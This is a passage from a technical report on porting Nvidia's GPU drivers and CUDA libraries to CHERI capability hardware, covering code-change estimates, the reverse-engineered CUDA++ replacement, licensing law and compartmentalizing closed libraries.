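Most of the changes correct a few coding habits that are harmless on ordinary processors. The most common is storing a pointer in an integer, as some of Nvidia's macros do. C had no standard integer type for pointers until 1999, so older programs often use `long`, which loses the tag. Programmers usually fix this by changing the type to `uintptr_t`, and compiler messages often show where the change is needed. Sometimes a program loses the tag long before it crashes, so the desktop team added a compiler warning for pointers that pass through a smaller integer.

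Programs also make new pointers by adjusting old ones. Suppose a program has a block of memory at address 5,000 and a pointer to byte 40 of that block, at 5,040. The program asks for a larger block, and the allocator moves the data to 9,000. libX11, the main X11 library, corrected its pointers by adding the distance of the move, here 4,000. This gives the right address, 9,040, and works on an ordinary processor. On CHERI, the pointer still carries the bounds of the old block, so the program crashes when it uses the pointer. The fix is to add 40 to the new block's pointer.

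Other code depends on pointers being 8 bytes long. CMake, a widely used build tool, used the pointer size to determine whether a machine was 32-bit or 64-bit, and a 16-byte pointer matched neither. An X11 library treated two structures as interchangeable even though one held pointers and the other `long` integers.

Packed structures, in which the programmer tells the compiler to leave out padding, are harder to port. If a 4-byte number comes first, the pointer after it starts at byte 4, where a capability cannot keep its tag. The porter has to change the layout or store the pointer somewhere else. Neither is easy if the structure must match a format that hardware or another program uses.

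Hand-written memory allocators need the most work. Many allocators store each block's size just before the block. When a program frees the block, the allocator uses the program's pointer to read the size. That read is out of bounds if the pointer covers only the block, as it should on CHERI. The allocator must therefore keep a wider capability of its own and use it to read the size.

*Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) reports that CHERI-specific code averages 2.31% of the lines in a group of allocators, nearly 90 times the rate for desktop software. The count includes only code that programmers had marked as CHERI-specific, so the real share is probably higher. Most allocators in CheriBSD's package collection had no such changes. They compiled correctly but crashed on even trivial programs. *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) cites allocators that needed changes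 to up to 10% of their code.

### Why language runtimes are harder

A language runtime, the software that runs programs in a language such as Python or Ruby, manages its own memory, packs extra information into pointers and inspects its own stack. Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa (2026) ported CRuby, the standard Ruby interpreter, to an emulated CHERI-RISC-V processor. They changed 464 of roughly 600,000 lines, or 0.077%, about three times the desktop rate.

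One problem was in the garbage collector, which frees objects that a program no longer needs. CRuby's collector searches the stack for anything that looks like a pointer to an object. It takes the address of a local variable as the top of the stack and scans from there. On CHERI, the bounds on that address cover only the variable, so the collector crashed on its second step. Liu and colleagues started from the processor's stack pointer instead, because its bounds cover the whole stack.

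The collector also marks live objects in a bitmap, an array of integers in which each bit stands for one object. CRuby used `uintptr_t` for these integers and calculated the number of bits in each from the type's size. On CHERI, the type occupies 128 bits, but only the lower 64 can hold a number. CRuby would therefore try to mark object 70 by setting bit 70 of the first integer, which is outside the usable 64. The repair is simple: use a plain 64-bit type, so that CRuby sets bit 6 of the second integer instead. However, the original code compiles and gives wrong results, and it may not crash.

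CHERI's validity tags also let CRuby's garbage collector distinguish a pointer from an integer with the same value, which it can't do on an ordinary processor. In one set of tests, Liu and colleagues counted 350 such integers that passed CRuby's existing checks.

The port passed 29,609 of CRuby's 34,046 tests. Of the 4,437 failures, 2,931 came from one test program that crashed and 818 from a missing library. The other 688 are unexplained. As a shortcut, the port gives each pointer to a Ruby object access to the whole memory page that the object is on, so a bug could still overwrite neighbouring objects.

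The figure of 464 lines leaves out two of the hardest parts. CRuby's just-in-time compilers translate Ruby into machine instructions while a program runs. Recompiling them is not enough, because they would still generate instructions for ordinary processors, so somebody has to write a version that generates CHERI instructions. Liu and colleagues also left out the foreign function interface, which lets Ruby programs call compiled libraries directly. Both gaps would matter on an AI server, because PyTorch programs usually run in a Python interpreter that calls compiled libraries for the heavy computation, and PyTorch can also generate its own code.

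Porting is much faster when developers have experience with similar code. The desktop team had already adapted the JavaScript engine in WebKit, Apple's browser software. The runtime that Qt uses for its interfaces resembles that engine, so the team ported it in only about a week, far less time than WebKit had taken.

### Operating-system kernels

Kernels should be a closer match for Nvidia's modules. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined CheriBSD's development history in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* to see what its pure-capability kernel had required. The main work took seven months from late 2020 and changed 16,850 lines. It built on support for pure-capability applications that CheriBSD's developers had been adding to the kernel since 2013.

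A typical FreeBSD driver reaches its hardware through shared kernel functions. Once CheriBSD's developers had adapted those functions to use capabilities, most drivers needed few changes of their own, often only a couple of lines. ZFS, a large and complex file system, needed about 500 lines of changes.

An older analysis gives a change rate of 1.4% for the FreeBSD kernel. In the desktop study, Watson and colleagues say this figure is unusually high because the same source also had to compile as hybrid code, in which programmers must label every capability by hand. A port that supported only pure-capability code would need fewer changes.

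Small changes can also leave protection weak. Drivers often have a physical address as a plain number and need a pointer to that memory. FreeBSD has a macro for this, and in CheriBSD it returns a capability that covers all the machine's physical memory. The developers added a safer version that covers a single page, but had converted only 107 of the macro's 401 uses when Li and colleagues counted. The other uses still work, but the processor would hardly ever catch an error in them.

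To estimate the benefit of porting drivers, Li and colleagues also examined 234 vulnerabilities in Linux drivers and judged that CHERI would block 38% of them. The share would rise to 70% with protection against the use of freed memory, which CheriBSD's kernel did not have. Rewriting the drivers in Rust would block 84% but take much more effort.

### An estimate for Nvidia's kernel modules

Debian's package of Nvidia's open kernel modules, release 555.58.02, contains 1,149,014 lines of C and 23,369 lines of C++, according to Debian's source archive, for a total of 1,172,383. Multiplying that total by each measured change rate gives a rough estimate of how many lines a port would change. The desktop rate of 0.026%, for example, gives about 305 lines.

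| Source of the rate | Share of lines changed | Lines to change in Nvidia's modules |
|---|---|---|
| Library in the defence study | 0.0226% | 265 |
| KDE desktop | 0.026% | 305 |
| Ruby interpreter | 0.077% | 903 |
| FreeBSD kernel, older analysis | 1.4% | 16,413 |
| Memory allocators, average | 2.31% | 27,082 |
| Memory allocators, highest | 10% | 117,238 |

The highest figure is more than 400 times the lowest, and neither is very plausible for a GPU driver. The lowest comes from desktop programs, which rarely handle raw addresses, and the highest from an allocator, which mostly handles them. The FreeBSD kernel is the most similar software in the table, but its rate is probably too high because of the hybrid labels and because big GPU drivers contain long lists of register definitions that need no changes. A few thousand changed lines seems a reasonable guess.

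Even 16,413 lines would be slightly fewer than CheriBSD's developers changed in their seven months on the kernel. They knew CHERI better than almost anyone, so another team might take longer. But AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, and one developer has used AI to help rebuild Nvidia's main kernel module. The initial port looks affordable for a company or a well-funded research group.

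### Why the estimate could be far off

A GPU driver handles ordinary host pointers, physical addresses, and addresses that are meaningful only to the GPU. It can store all of them in 64-bit integers, but only those that the host later uses as pointers need to become capabilities. A compiler cannot always tell which these are, so a programmer may have to follow an address through many functions to find out, and might spend a day reading code to change one line.

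The porters in these studies could also usually change the code on both sides of an interface. If a field was too small for a capability, they made it larger and recompiled everything that used it. A porter working with Nvidia's closed libraries and firmware would often have to write translation code instead. The rates in the table include little work of that kind.

A GPU driver would also be harder to test. The desktop and Ruby teams could work in emulators, but a driver has to run with a real GPU attached to a CHERI machine. It also needs a pure-capability Linux kernel, which the CHERI Alliance describes as only partially ported.

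After that, the team would have to keep up with Nvidia's releases. Debian's comparison of releases 535.216.01 and 535.247.01, two maintenance updates about six months apart, shows 94 changed files, with 2,168 lines added and 434 removed. Moving to a new branch involves much larger changes. By Debian's counts, the source grew by 110,595 lines, from 1,055,621 in release 535.261.03 to 1,166,216 in release 550.163.01.

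Software can merge most of a small port into a new release automatically, because few of Nvidia's edits will touch the same lines. The release's new code is a bigger concern, because Nvidia's programmers have no reason to avoid coding habits that cause failures only on CHERI. If the more than 100,000 added lines needed changes at the desktop rate, the team would have to find and fix about 29 of them. At the older FreeBSD rate, the number would be about 1,550.

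The Linux kernel changes as well, and it has no stable interface for drivers. *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* (2025) lists between 705,000 and 1.65 million modified lines in each release from 5.11 to 6.10. Nvidia adapts its modules to new versions of ordinary Linux, but a CHERI team would have to adapt them to whichever version the CHERI kernel was based on.

The desktop team avoided much of this upkeep by sending its fixes to the projects that owned the code, which accepted nearly all of them. According to the CHERI Alliance's *User space support*, developers maintain separate forks for fixes that projects do not accept. Nvidia said in *NVIDIA Releases Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (2022) that it would review outside patches and include approved ones in later releases. Many CHERI fixes, such as replacing `long` with `uintptr_t`, make no difference on ordinary processors, so Nvidia could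 accept them with little downside, and the CHERI team would then have fewer fixes to maintain.

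## Replacing CUDA's libraries on an Nvidia DGX Spark

Outsiders can suggest CHERI fixes for the kernel modules but not for libcuda, the CUDA runtime or the mathematics libraries, so without Nvidia's help they would have to write replacements for those libraries. In October 2026, M. Drake Stapleton reported in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* that one engineer directing AI coding agents had written such replacements for a single machine and used them to run a 35-billion-parameter language model. Until recently, that looked like a job for a large company.

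The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells to AI developers. Its GB10 chip combines an ordinary Arm processor with a Blackwell GPU, and the two share one pool of memory. CUDA++, the replacement for CUDA's libraries, runs without any of Nvidia's user-space software. Nobody appears to have compiled it for CHERI, but its source is public under the MIT licence, so anyone could try.

### Reaching the kernel module without libcuda

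In CUDA++, a client of about 900 lines replaces the part of libcuda that communicates with the kernel module. The public headers of Nvidia's open modules define the requests this client sends, but they don't document which requests a program must make, or in what order, before the GPU will accept work.

Adventures with TinyGrad's *Misc 3*, a page from an online tutorial, works through the opening steps on a laptop with an RTX 3080:

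1. The program asks the kernel module for a root client, an object that will own everything else it creates. The module returns a number, called a handle, that identifies the object.
2. It initializes the module that manages shared memory.
3. It asks which GPUs the machine has.
4. It creates a device object under the root client and a subdevice under that, passing the parent's handle each time.
5. It creates an object for the registers that ordinary programs may use, and maps 65,536 bytes of them into its own memory.

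The tutorial then returns to libcuda for the rest. A complete client must also allocate GPU memory, create a command queue and submit work to it, as Stapleton's does. Such a client can be short because, according to gVisor's design notes, ioctls mainly carry control requests, while the application's data moves through mapped memory.

This is probably the most useful part of the project for a CHERI port, because a recompiled client would not need a compatibility layer to translate its requests. It would use the same larger structures as the kernel module and send genuine capabilities.

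The register mapping could be much smaller too. The client announces new work by writing to a single 32-bit register, so the kernel could give it a capability covering only those four bytes instead of all 65,536. CAPIO did much the same for a network card.

### Recovering the GPU's machine code

A program that replaces cuBLAS needs its own GPU code. Nvidia documents an intermediate language, PTX, which its closed compiler turns into SASS, the GPU's machine code. Nvidia also publishes a disassembler that turns SASS into readable text, but for recent data-center GPUs it publishes no assembler to do the reverse, according to *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with 𝔽₂ Linear Algebra* (2026).

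Stapleton worked out the encoding from Nvidia's compiler, the open-source compiler in Mesa, and the chip itself. Stapleton gave Nvidia's compiler small test programs and studied the machine code it produced. Suppose one program adds two registers and puts the sum in register 4, and a second puts it in register 5. In binary, 4 is 100 and 5 is 101, so if the machine code differs in one bit, that bit is probably the lowest bit of the destination register. Comparing the first program with a third that uses register 6 (110) reveals the next bit.

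The encoder paper turns this into a systematic method. Let *x* be the *n* bits that describe an instruction's operands and *y* the 128-bit instruction. The method assumes that *y* = *Ax* + *b*, where *A* is a table of zeros and ones, *b* is a fixed pattern of bits, and 1 + 1 = 0. If so, *n* + 1 suitably varied examples are enough to determine *A* and *b*. An instruction with 40 operand bits would need 41 examples out of about a trillion possible combinations.

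The resulting tool, F2Asm, learned from 3,225 compiled GPU binaries and reproduced their machine code exactly. It covers data-center chips from the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. The paper appeared in August 2026, about three months before NVIDIA (2026) announced general support for its Vera Rubin platform in CUDA 13.5. It could include Rubin that early because preview releases of CUDA already contained Rubin code. *EoSS*, from Purdue University, extracted instruction formats more directly, from data inside Nvidia's own tools. It covers seven generations, from Volta to Blackwell, with between 443 and 1,239 kinds of executable instruction in each.

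Correctly encoded instructions can still produce wrong results. According to *basalt*, a checking tool for desktop Blackwell GPUs, 21 of an instruction's 128 bits control scheduling, including how many cycles to wait before the next instruction. The hardware does not detect a wait that is too short. If a multiplication takes four cycles and the code waits only two, the next instruction reads the register's old value, and the program finishes normally with a wrong answer.

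Rounding caused another difficulty, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, since 100.4 rounds down each time, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first, since 100.8 rounds up. The units that multiply matrices add many numbers together, and Nvidia doesn't document the machine code that drives them. Stapleton therefore tried candidate models of the chip's arithmetic until one matched every output bit for bit.

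### Launching a program

CUDA++ runs a GPU program by writing a list of commands into memory that the GPU can read. Mesa's *Hardware docs* explain that each command consists of a method, which identifies an operation or setting, and some data. For instance, one method makes the GPU wait until it is idle. The commands start a computation by referring the GPU to a launch descriptor (QMD), which gives the program's address, the number of threads, and the location of the program's inputs.

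libcuda normally builds the descriptor. CUDA++ fills it in directly and issues its commands in the order that the open NVK driver uses. Developers who need an order that NVK doesn't cover can record one from Nvidia's driver with a tool called envyhooks, which Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* recommends.

CHERI should cause little trouble here, because the addresses in the descriptor are ones that only the GPU uses.

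### How well the replacement works

The first GPU program ran on 26 September 2026. By 2 October, CUDA++ had passed its numerical tests. Some of these tests checked nine mathematical functions, from the family that includes sine and exponential, on every possible 32-bit input, nearly 4.3 billion values per function. On 21 October, CUDA++ served the language model with no CUDA libraries loaded in its process.

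The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its output was identical to an exact reference computed on the host processor. In a calculation this long, a misread register or a wrong rounding rule would very likely have caused a mismatch, so the match is good evidence that the GPU code is right for that model. cuBLAS might still give slightly different results, because it may add numbers in a different order.

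CUDA++'s own test programs reached 115.14 TFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations per second) on the matrix units and read memory at 195.1 gigabytes per second, about 71% of the 273 gigabytes per second Nvidia advertises for the machine. A real model will run below both measured speeds. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison with cuBLAS on a GB10, which would be more useful than these figures.

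For a single user, memory speed probably matters more than arithmetic speed. If a model reads 3 billion one-byte parameters to produce each token, a memory bandwidth of 195.1 gigabytes per second limits it to at most about 65 tokens per second, however good the matrix routines are. Training and serving many users at once do more arithmetic for each byte read, so Nvidia's years of tuning would matter more for those uses.

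Nvidia may also be unusually easy to compete with on the GB10. In the forum thread *Request for sm_121-tuned kernels in cuDNN/cuBLAS*, a user complained that training ran much slower on a DGX Spark than on an RTX 4080 and asked for routines tuned to the GB10. The RTX 4080's memory is more than twice as fast, though, so software can't explain the whole gap.

The project still uses Nvidia's open kernel module, although Stapleton reports that a replacement is in progress. The GSP firmware is also still Nvidia's because the chip checks its signature. The engineer relied on Nvidia's compiler to learn the encoding, but the compiler isn't used at run time. The project publishes a list of features it has not yet proved to work.

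CUDA++ supports one GPU model, and the work needed to support others would vary. A reply in *DGX Spark (SM121) Software Support is Severely Lacking*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, explains that the GB10 belongs to the same architecture family as the GeForce RTX 50 cards but lacks the newer matrix instructions of the data-center GB200. Extending CUDA++ to one of those GeForce cards therefore looks fairly easy. A data-center version would need new matrix routines, although F2Asm already provides an assembler for such chips.

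### tinygrad's Nvidia driver

tiny corp, a small AI company, had taken a similar route before Stapleton. It maintains tinygrad, an open-source machine-learning framework that generates its own GPU programs. tinygrad's *Runtimes* page lists two ways to use an Nvidia GPU: a CUDA backend that relies on Nvidia's software, and a backend named NV. tinygrad's *HCQ Compatible Runtime* describes how backends like NV put commands straight into the hardware's queues, without going through CUDA. A typical sequence waits for a signal, runs a program and sends another signal.

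tinygrad has even worked without Nvidia's kernel module. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that tiny corp had an Nvidia GPU running on a MacBook through a USB4 dock. Apple's macOS had dropped Nvidia support years earlier, so tiny corp wrote its own driver, which Apple later approved, according to TechSpot. The driver works only with GPUs that have a GSP, which means it still depends on Nvidia's signed firmware.

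According to its instructions, tinygrad's *TinyGPU* installs as a driver extension, which runs outside the kernel on macOS. Metzger and colleagues moved Panfrost out of the kernel for security, and tiny corp ended up with a similar arrangement on a much larger GPU, but without CHERI.

tinygrad is less independent of Nvidia's compiler. Its early MacBook test used the open compiler from NVK, but the current macOS instructions install nvcc, Nvidia's CUDA compiler.

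Most of tinygrad is written in Python, so a CHERI port would start by recompiling the Python interpreter, but that would not fix everything. The tutorial, which borrows tinygrad's bindings, maps the GPU's registers, receives their address as a Python integer and converts it to a pointer. In pure-capability Python, this would fail for the same reason that storing a pointer in a `long` does.

An operator would also have to write or convert models for tinygrad, since existing PyTorch programs don't run on it unchanged.

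### The closed mathematics libraries

CUDA++ and tinygrad avoid cuBLAS and cuDNN by supplying GPU programs for the operations they need. A general replacement would have to handle far more matrix sizes, number formats and GPU generations, most of which an operator who serves one model can ignore.

Another option is to keep Nvidia's ready-made GPU programs and replace only the host code that launches them. *LibreCUDA*, an open-source project, can load compiled CUDA programs onto a GPU and start them without Nvidia's runtime. NVK's new extension also loads such programs, but it needs code compatible with the user's GPU (James, 2026, *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support*).

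Using cuBLAS's GPU programs without its host code would require more than launching them, because the host code also chooses which program to run and prepares the inputs in an undocumented form. CUTLASS, a library of matrix routines that Nvidia publishes as source code, would be easier to use this way because developers can see what inputs each routine takes. They could compile its GPU code on an ordinary computer and copy the result to the CHERI machine.

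An operator who keeps closed GPU programs may want to inspect them. Wan, Tan and Tian (2026) built NVLift so that researchers can analyse SASS programs for security flaws. It translates SASS into the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler system.

Writing a new libcuda underneath Nvidia's cuBLAS would gain much less, because the part of cuBLAS that runs on the CPU would still be a binary that uses ordinary pointers. It would also be harder than reimplementing the documented CUDA functions. *SigmaTrace* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring network traffic from GPUs, found that programs reach most of the CUDA driver's functions through undocumented internal tables. A new libcuda would have to reproduce those tables so that Nvidia's libraries could find the functions they need.

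### NCCL and training on several GPUs

Nvidia publishes the source code for NCCL, which combines results from several GPUs, but the build instructions in NVIDIA's *NCCL* repository require an installed copy of CUDA. CUDA's compiler, nvcc, compiles the part that runs on the GPU. A CHERI compiler could in principle compile the host code, but the finished library would still call the CUDA runtime to allocate memory and launch programs, and no pure-capability CUDA runtime exists.

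Someone could write replacements for just the CUDA functions that NCCL uses, which is a much smaller task than replacing all of CUDA. They would also need to check the structures that NCCL's host code shares with its GPU code, since the two would use pointers of different sizes.

Fast links between GPUs matter in training. In a common arrangement, each GPU works on different examples and calculates how every parameter should change. The GPUs then add up their results, an operation called all-reduce. If *n* GPUs are connected in a ring and each has *S* bytes of results, each one sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *S* bytes. For eight GPUs with 70 gigabytes each, that is 122.5 gigabytes per GPU at every step. Sending it would take about 2.5 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second, or 0.27 seconds at 450 gigabytes per second.

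NCCL supports PCI Express, NVLink, the NVSwitch chips that join many NVLink connections, and InfiniBand networks between servers. The GB10 has one GPU, so running a model on it uses none of the code for sharing memory between GPUs. A training version of CUDA++ would have to add that code, along with GPU programs that calculate parameter updates.

Some systems let the GPU start network transfers itself. The host's capability checks would not cover those transfers, so a CHERI server would have to rely on its IOMMU and the network adapter's own access controls.

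### How AI agents change the cost

CUDA++ went from its first working GPU program to its first complete language model in less than four weeks. nvdriver's developer also used AI to reproduce a closed driver. Two projects are a small sample, but they make it hard to argue that only Nvidia has the resources to write a pure-capability replacement for libcuda.

This kind of work suits AI agents because they can check their answers. They can see whether each instruction matches the compiler's output, and every test on the chip gives a definite result. Stapleton also used mutation testing, which means deliberately adding faults to a program to see whether its tests catch them.

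Maintenance is a harder question. tiny corp's *tinygrad* guidelines warn that the project will reject any code from new contributors that looks AI-written and may ban the sender, because "No human should waste time reading AI slop." The objection is mostly about reviewers' time, since an agent can write a driver faster than people can check it. Somebody also has to understand the driver when the next GPU generation breaks it.

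Tests of numerical output also miss many security flaws. A client could produce 1,048,576 correct values, as CUDA++ did in a public test on 22 October, and still write past the end of a buffer when it gets an unexpected request. Compiling the client for CHERI would turn many such mistakes into exceptions. Code that agents write quickly may therefore benefit more from capabilities than code that people have tested for ten years.

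### What Nvidia's licences and the law allow

Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit has long barred users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling any part of it. It has also barred them from reverse engineering programs the toolkit produces in order to translate them for non-Nvidia hardware. This second restriction does not seem to apply to CUDA++, which runs on an Nvidia GPU. The kernel module's headers are under the permissive MIT licence instead.

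How the licence applies to the compiler is less clear. Developers can learn how the GPU's machine code works by compiling small programs and studying the output, without examining the compiler's internals, but one could still argue that this counts as reverse engineering. Extracting data from inside Nvidia's tools, as *EoSS* did, looks closer to what the licence forbids.

American copyright law is fairly generous to developers of compatible software. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed a games company to disassemble Sega's code because it had no other way to learn how to make compatible games. *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) extended this to a company that wrote a substitute for the PlayStation's built-in software. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java's interface declarations was fair use. That ruling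 would help someone who reused the names and formats of CUDA's functions.

Contracts are a greater risk in the United States. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have allowed the practice. A developer who accepted Nvidia's terms could therefore be liable for breach of contract even after winning on copyright.

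European law gives developers firmer protection. The EU's Software Directive (2009) lets a lawful user observe and test a program to learn the ideas behind it. It also permits decompiling when this is indispensable to making an independently written program work with the original, as long as the information isn't already readily available and the developer decompiles only the necessary parts. Contract terms that take away these rights are void. But developers may not use what they learn to write a program that is substantially similar in its expression, and they may share it only where interoperability requires.

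Stapleton calls CUDA++ a clean-room project. In a traditional clean room, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team writes new code from that specification alone. Separate AI agents could perhaps fill the two roles, but a court would probably want records of what each agent had seen. None of these laws would require Nvidia to sign an outsider's firmware.

### What a CHERI version would need

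On the DGX Spark, an operator can now compile nearly all the host software needed to serve a model. Abbott, Geay de Montenon and Benc (2026), in *Building a custom Red Hat Enterprise Linux kernel for NVIDIA DGX Spark*, explain how to build both the Linux kernel and Nvidia's GPU driver for it from source, and CUDA++ can take the place of the closed libraries above them. A CHERI port would treat the parts differently:

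| Part | Work for a CHERI port |
|---|---|
| Linux and Nvidia's kernel module | Port both as pure-capability code |
| CUDA++'s client | Recompile it and check every structure it shares with the kernel module |
| CUDA++'s GPU programs | None, because they run on the GPU |
| Program that serves the model | Recompile it and fix any code that stores pointers in integers |
| PyTorch | Recompile it and write a new backend that uses CUDA++ |
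| NCCL | Recompile the host code and replace the CUDA functions it calls |
| GSP firmware | None, because it also runs on the GPU |

Supporting PyTorch would be the largest job for anyone who wants to do more than serve one model. PyTorch relies on CUDA functions in hundreds of places, and CUDA++ has so far had to support only the operations that its own programs use.

The Spark can't be the test machine, since its Arm processor doesn't support capabilities and comes in the same package as the GPU. The nearest available substitute would be a Morello board with a GeForce RTX 50 card in one of its PCI Express slots. The card has its own memory, so the client would have to copy the weights to it instead of using a shared pool. The encoding and most of the GPU programs should carry over.

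A team could then repeat the 1,048,576-value test on Morello. If the same GPU programs gave the right answers with an ordinary host and wrong ones with Morello, the fault would almost certainly be in the ported host code. The team would also need to test the client with oversized buffers and stale pointers, because a port can pass every numerical test while its capabilities cover far more memory than they should.

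## Running Nvidia's binaries unchanged behind a boundary

CUDA++ can replace Nvidia's libraries on one machine, but an operator who depends on PyTorch or cuDNN would probably prefer to keep the originals. The operator could run Nvidia's libraries in a hybrid compartment inside the AI program's process, or run the whole program in a sandbox that screens its requests to the driver. The operator could also move the libraries and the GPU into a virtual machine, or onto another server, and send CUDA calls there. All of these options can protect the rest of the host from a compromised library, but the library could still read the weights, because they pass through it on their way to the GPU.

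### A compartment for ordinary binaries

The default data capability can confine an old binary's loads and stores to one region of memory, and a second register, the program counter capability, limits which instructions the binary can execute. Morello runs standard Arm software (Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, 2023, *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform*), so the Arm version of libcuda could in principle run there in such a sandbox.

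Morello can also add the sandbox's starting address to every address the old code uses. In a sandbox that starts at 1,000,000, an instruction that loads address 500 would read 1,000,500, so several copies of a library could use the same addresses without colliding. The extra addition slows down one of the most timing-sensitive parts of a processor, so a commercial chip might leave it out. It would also work poorly with libcuda. According to gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the module for shared memory requires each mapping's address to equal its offset in the device file, and adding the starting address would break that match.

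CHERI's compiler will not link pure-capability code to ordinary libraries, according to the University of Cambridge's *CHERI Frequently Asked Questions*. The program therefore needs a wrapper, a small library that accepts capabilities from the program and passes ordinary addresses to Nvidia's libraries. The CHERI project has long had this idea, but nobody appears to have built such a wrapper for CUDA.

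In *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2023) measured how long it takes to enter a hybrid compartment on Morello. A small trusted program, the switcher, keeps every compartment's capabilities in memory that no compartment can access. When one compartment calls another, the switcher loads the called compartment's capabilities and stack, then jumps to the requested function. More than 99.9% of switches took under 400 processor cycles, or 0.16 microseconds at Morello's 2.5 gigahertz, and the slowest took 900 to 1,000 cycles.

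### Copying weights to the GPU

cudaMemcpy, the CUDA function that copies data between main memory and GPU memory, takes a destination, a source, a length and a direction. Suppose a pure-capability program has 4,000 bytes of weights at addresses 20,000 to 23,999 and an encryption key at address 30,000. Nvidia's libraries run in a compartment whose default data capability covers addresses 65,536 to 131,071 (a real one would cover many gigabytes). The program has already reserved GPU memory at GPU address 7,000,000. A copy would then go like this:

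1. The program calls the wrapper's version of cudaMemcpy with a capability for the weights, the GPU address, the length and the direction.
2. The wrapper checks that the capability has a valid tag, permits reading, and covers 4,000 bytes from its current address.
3. The wrapper copies those bytes into a buffer at address 100,000, inside the compartment's region.
4. It clears any capabilities that the compartment should not have from the processor's registers. It then asks the switcher to call Nvidia's cudaMemcpy with four ordinary numbers: 7,000,000, 100,000, 4,000 and a code for the direction.
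5. Nvidia's function sends the data to the GPU as usual and returns an error code, with zero meaning success.
6. The switcher restores the program's capabilities, and the wrapper passes the code back.

If the program asked for 5,000 bytes by mistake, the wrapper would refuse at step 2. On an ordinary server, cudaMemcpy would probably also send the GPU the 1,000 bytes that follow the weights in memory. When data is copied from the GPU, the wrapper checks that the program's capability permits writing and covers enough memory, lets Nvidia's function fill the buffer in the region, and then copies the result to the program's memory.

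The GPU address is just a number, so the hardware does not check it. The wrapper could keep its own list of GPU allocations and reject a copy that would run past the end of one.

The copy in step 3 may add less time than it seems. When a program passes ordinary memory to cudaMemcpy, CUDA usually copies the data into a pinned buffer (memory that the operating system will not move) before the GPU reads it. If the wrapper's buffer is already pinned, CUDA can skip its own copy. Even if CUDA still made that copy, a server that copies 20 gigabytes a second would need only 3.5 extra seconds to load 70 gigabytes of weights. After that, a language model mostly exchanges small amounts of data with the host.

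Other CUDA functions are harder to wrap. To launch a GPU program, the caller passes an array of pointers to the program's arguments, and the wrapper needs the size of each argument to copy it. An asynchronous copy function returns before the GPU has read the data, so the wrapper must keep the buffer intact until the GPU finishes. Some functions take the address of a routine for CUDA to call later, so the wrapper would have to give the compartment a controlled way to call code outside it.

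There are also a great many functions to wrap. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) intercepted more than 1,000, from six libraries, to build *Gleam*, which forwards CUDA calls over a network. A wrapper for one model server could cover far fewer, and a generator or an AI agent could write much of the code because it follows a pattern.

### What sharing memory would give up

The wrapper could avoid copying if the compartment could read the program's memory directly. CHERI's preferred method is to pass the callee a capability for each object, which grants access to that object and nothing else. Kressel and colleagues did this with five small functions from libsodium, a cryptography library, and their benchmark ran between 0.144% and 12.207% slower. But they had to edit the functions to use capabilities, which nobody outside Nvidia can do with libcuda.

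They also tried extending the default capabilities of two compartments so that they overlap in a shared region, which requires fewer code changes. They used this method to separate the file-system code in SQLite, a small database, from the rest of the program in under two days, changing fewer than 300 lines. The separation made the SQLite benchmark take more than twice as long, mainly because it called the file system constantly, but it still ran 1.4 times as fast as on ordinary Linux on the same board.

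In the cudaMemcpy example, the operator could extend the compartment's region down to address 16,384. Nvidia's function could then read the weights at 20,000 without a copy, but it could also read the encryption key at 30,000. The wrapper would still check the length at the start of each call, but a faulty library could still run past the end of the weights and overwrite the program's other data. A hostile library could also change a value after the program checked it but before the program used it.

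A default capability covers one continuous range, so the operator can't exclude a key stored in the middle of it. It would be better to load the weights from storage directly into the compartment's region and keep everything else outside. This avoids copying the weights and gives up little secrecy, since the library would have access to them anyway.

### Getting around the compartment

libcuda also needs a C library, threads and an operating system to talk to. Sartakov, Vilanova and colleagues (2022) built a compartment that supplies all of these in *CAP-VMs*. Each compartment holds an unmodified program, its libraries and a small version of Linux that runs as a library. A trusted monitor with about 5,200 lines of C starts the compartments and passes requests to the real operating system, and capability-aware code copies data between them. When they isolated a cryptography library from a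 Python program, the program ran up to 12% slower. They tested on a slow CHERI processor on an FPGA and on a faster RISC-V board without CHERI, where they replaced the capability instructions with ordinary ones. The faster board therefore gave realistic timings but no protection.

The host kernel in *CAP-VMs* must ignore system calls that come directly from a compartment, because the kernel can reach memory that the compartment cannot. If libcuda could call the kernel directly to read a file into address 30,000, the kernel might overwrite the encryption key.

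libcuda can't work without system calls, though, and some of Nvidia's are dangerous here. One kind of ioctl takes an address in the program's memory, pins the pages that start there and makes them available to the GPU. A compromised library could send address 28,672, the start of the 4,096-byte page that holds the key. It could then tell the GPU to copy that page into its own region. Neither step involves a forbidden load by the library, so the processor would not object.

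To prevent this, the kernel has to check addresses in ioctls against the compartment's region rather than the whole process. The ioctl compatibility layer described earlier could do this by deriving its capabilities from the compartment's. No one has tested this with Nvidia's driver, and a single unchecked request could defeat the compartment.

Another danger is that code in a compartment can obtain capabilities it should not have. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that let malicious code escape library compartments on both systems. Some called functions such as `dlopen`, which loads a library, to get capabilities that only the dynamic linker should have had. Others searched the stack and heap for capabilities left behind by earlier code, then followed each one to find more. In the paper's demonstration, a malicious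 library read a private key from the main program.

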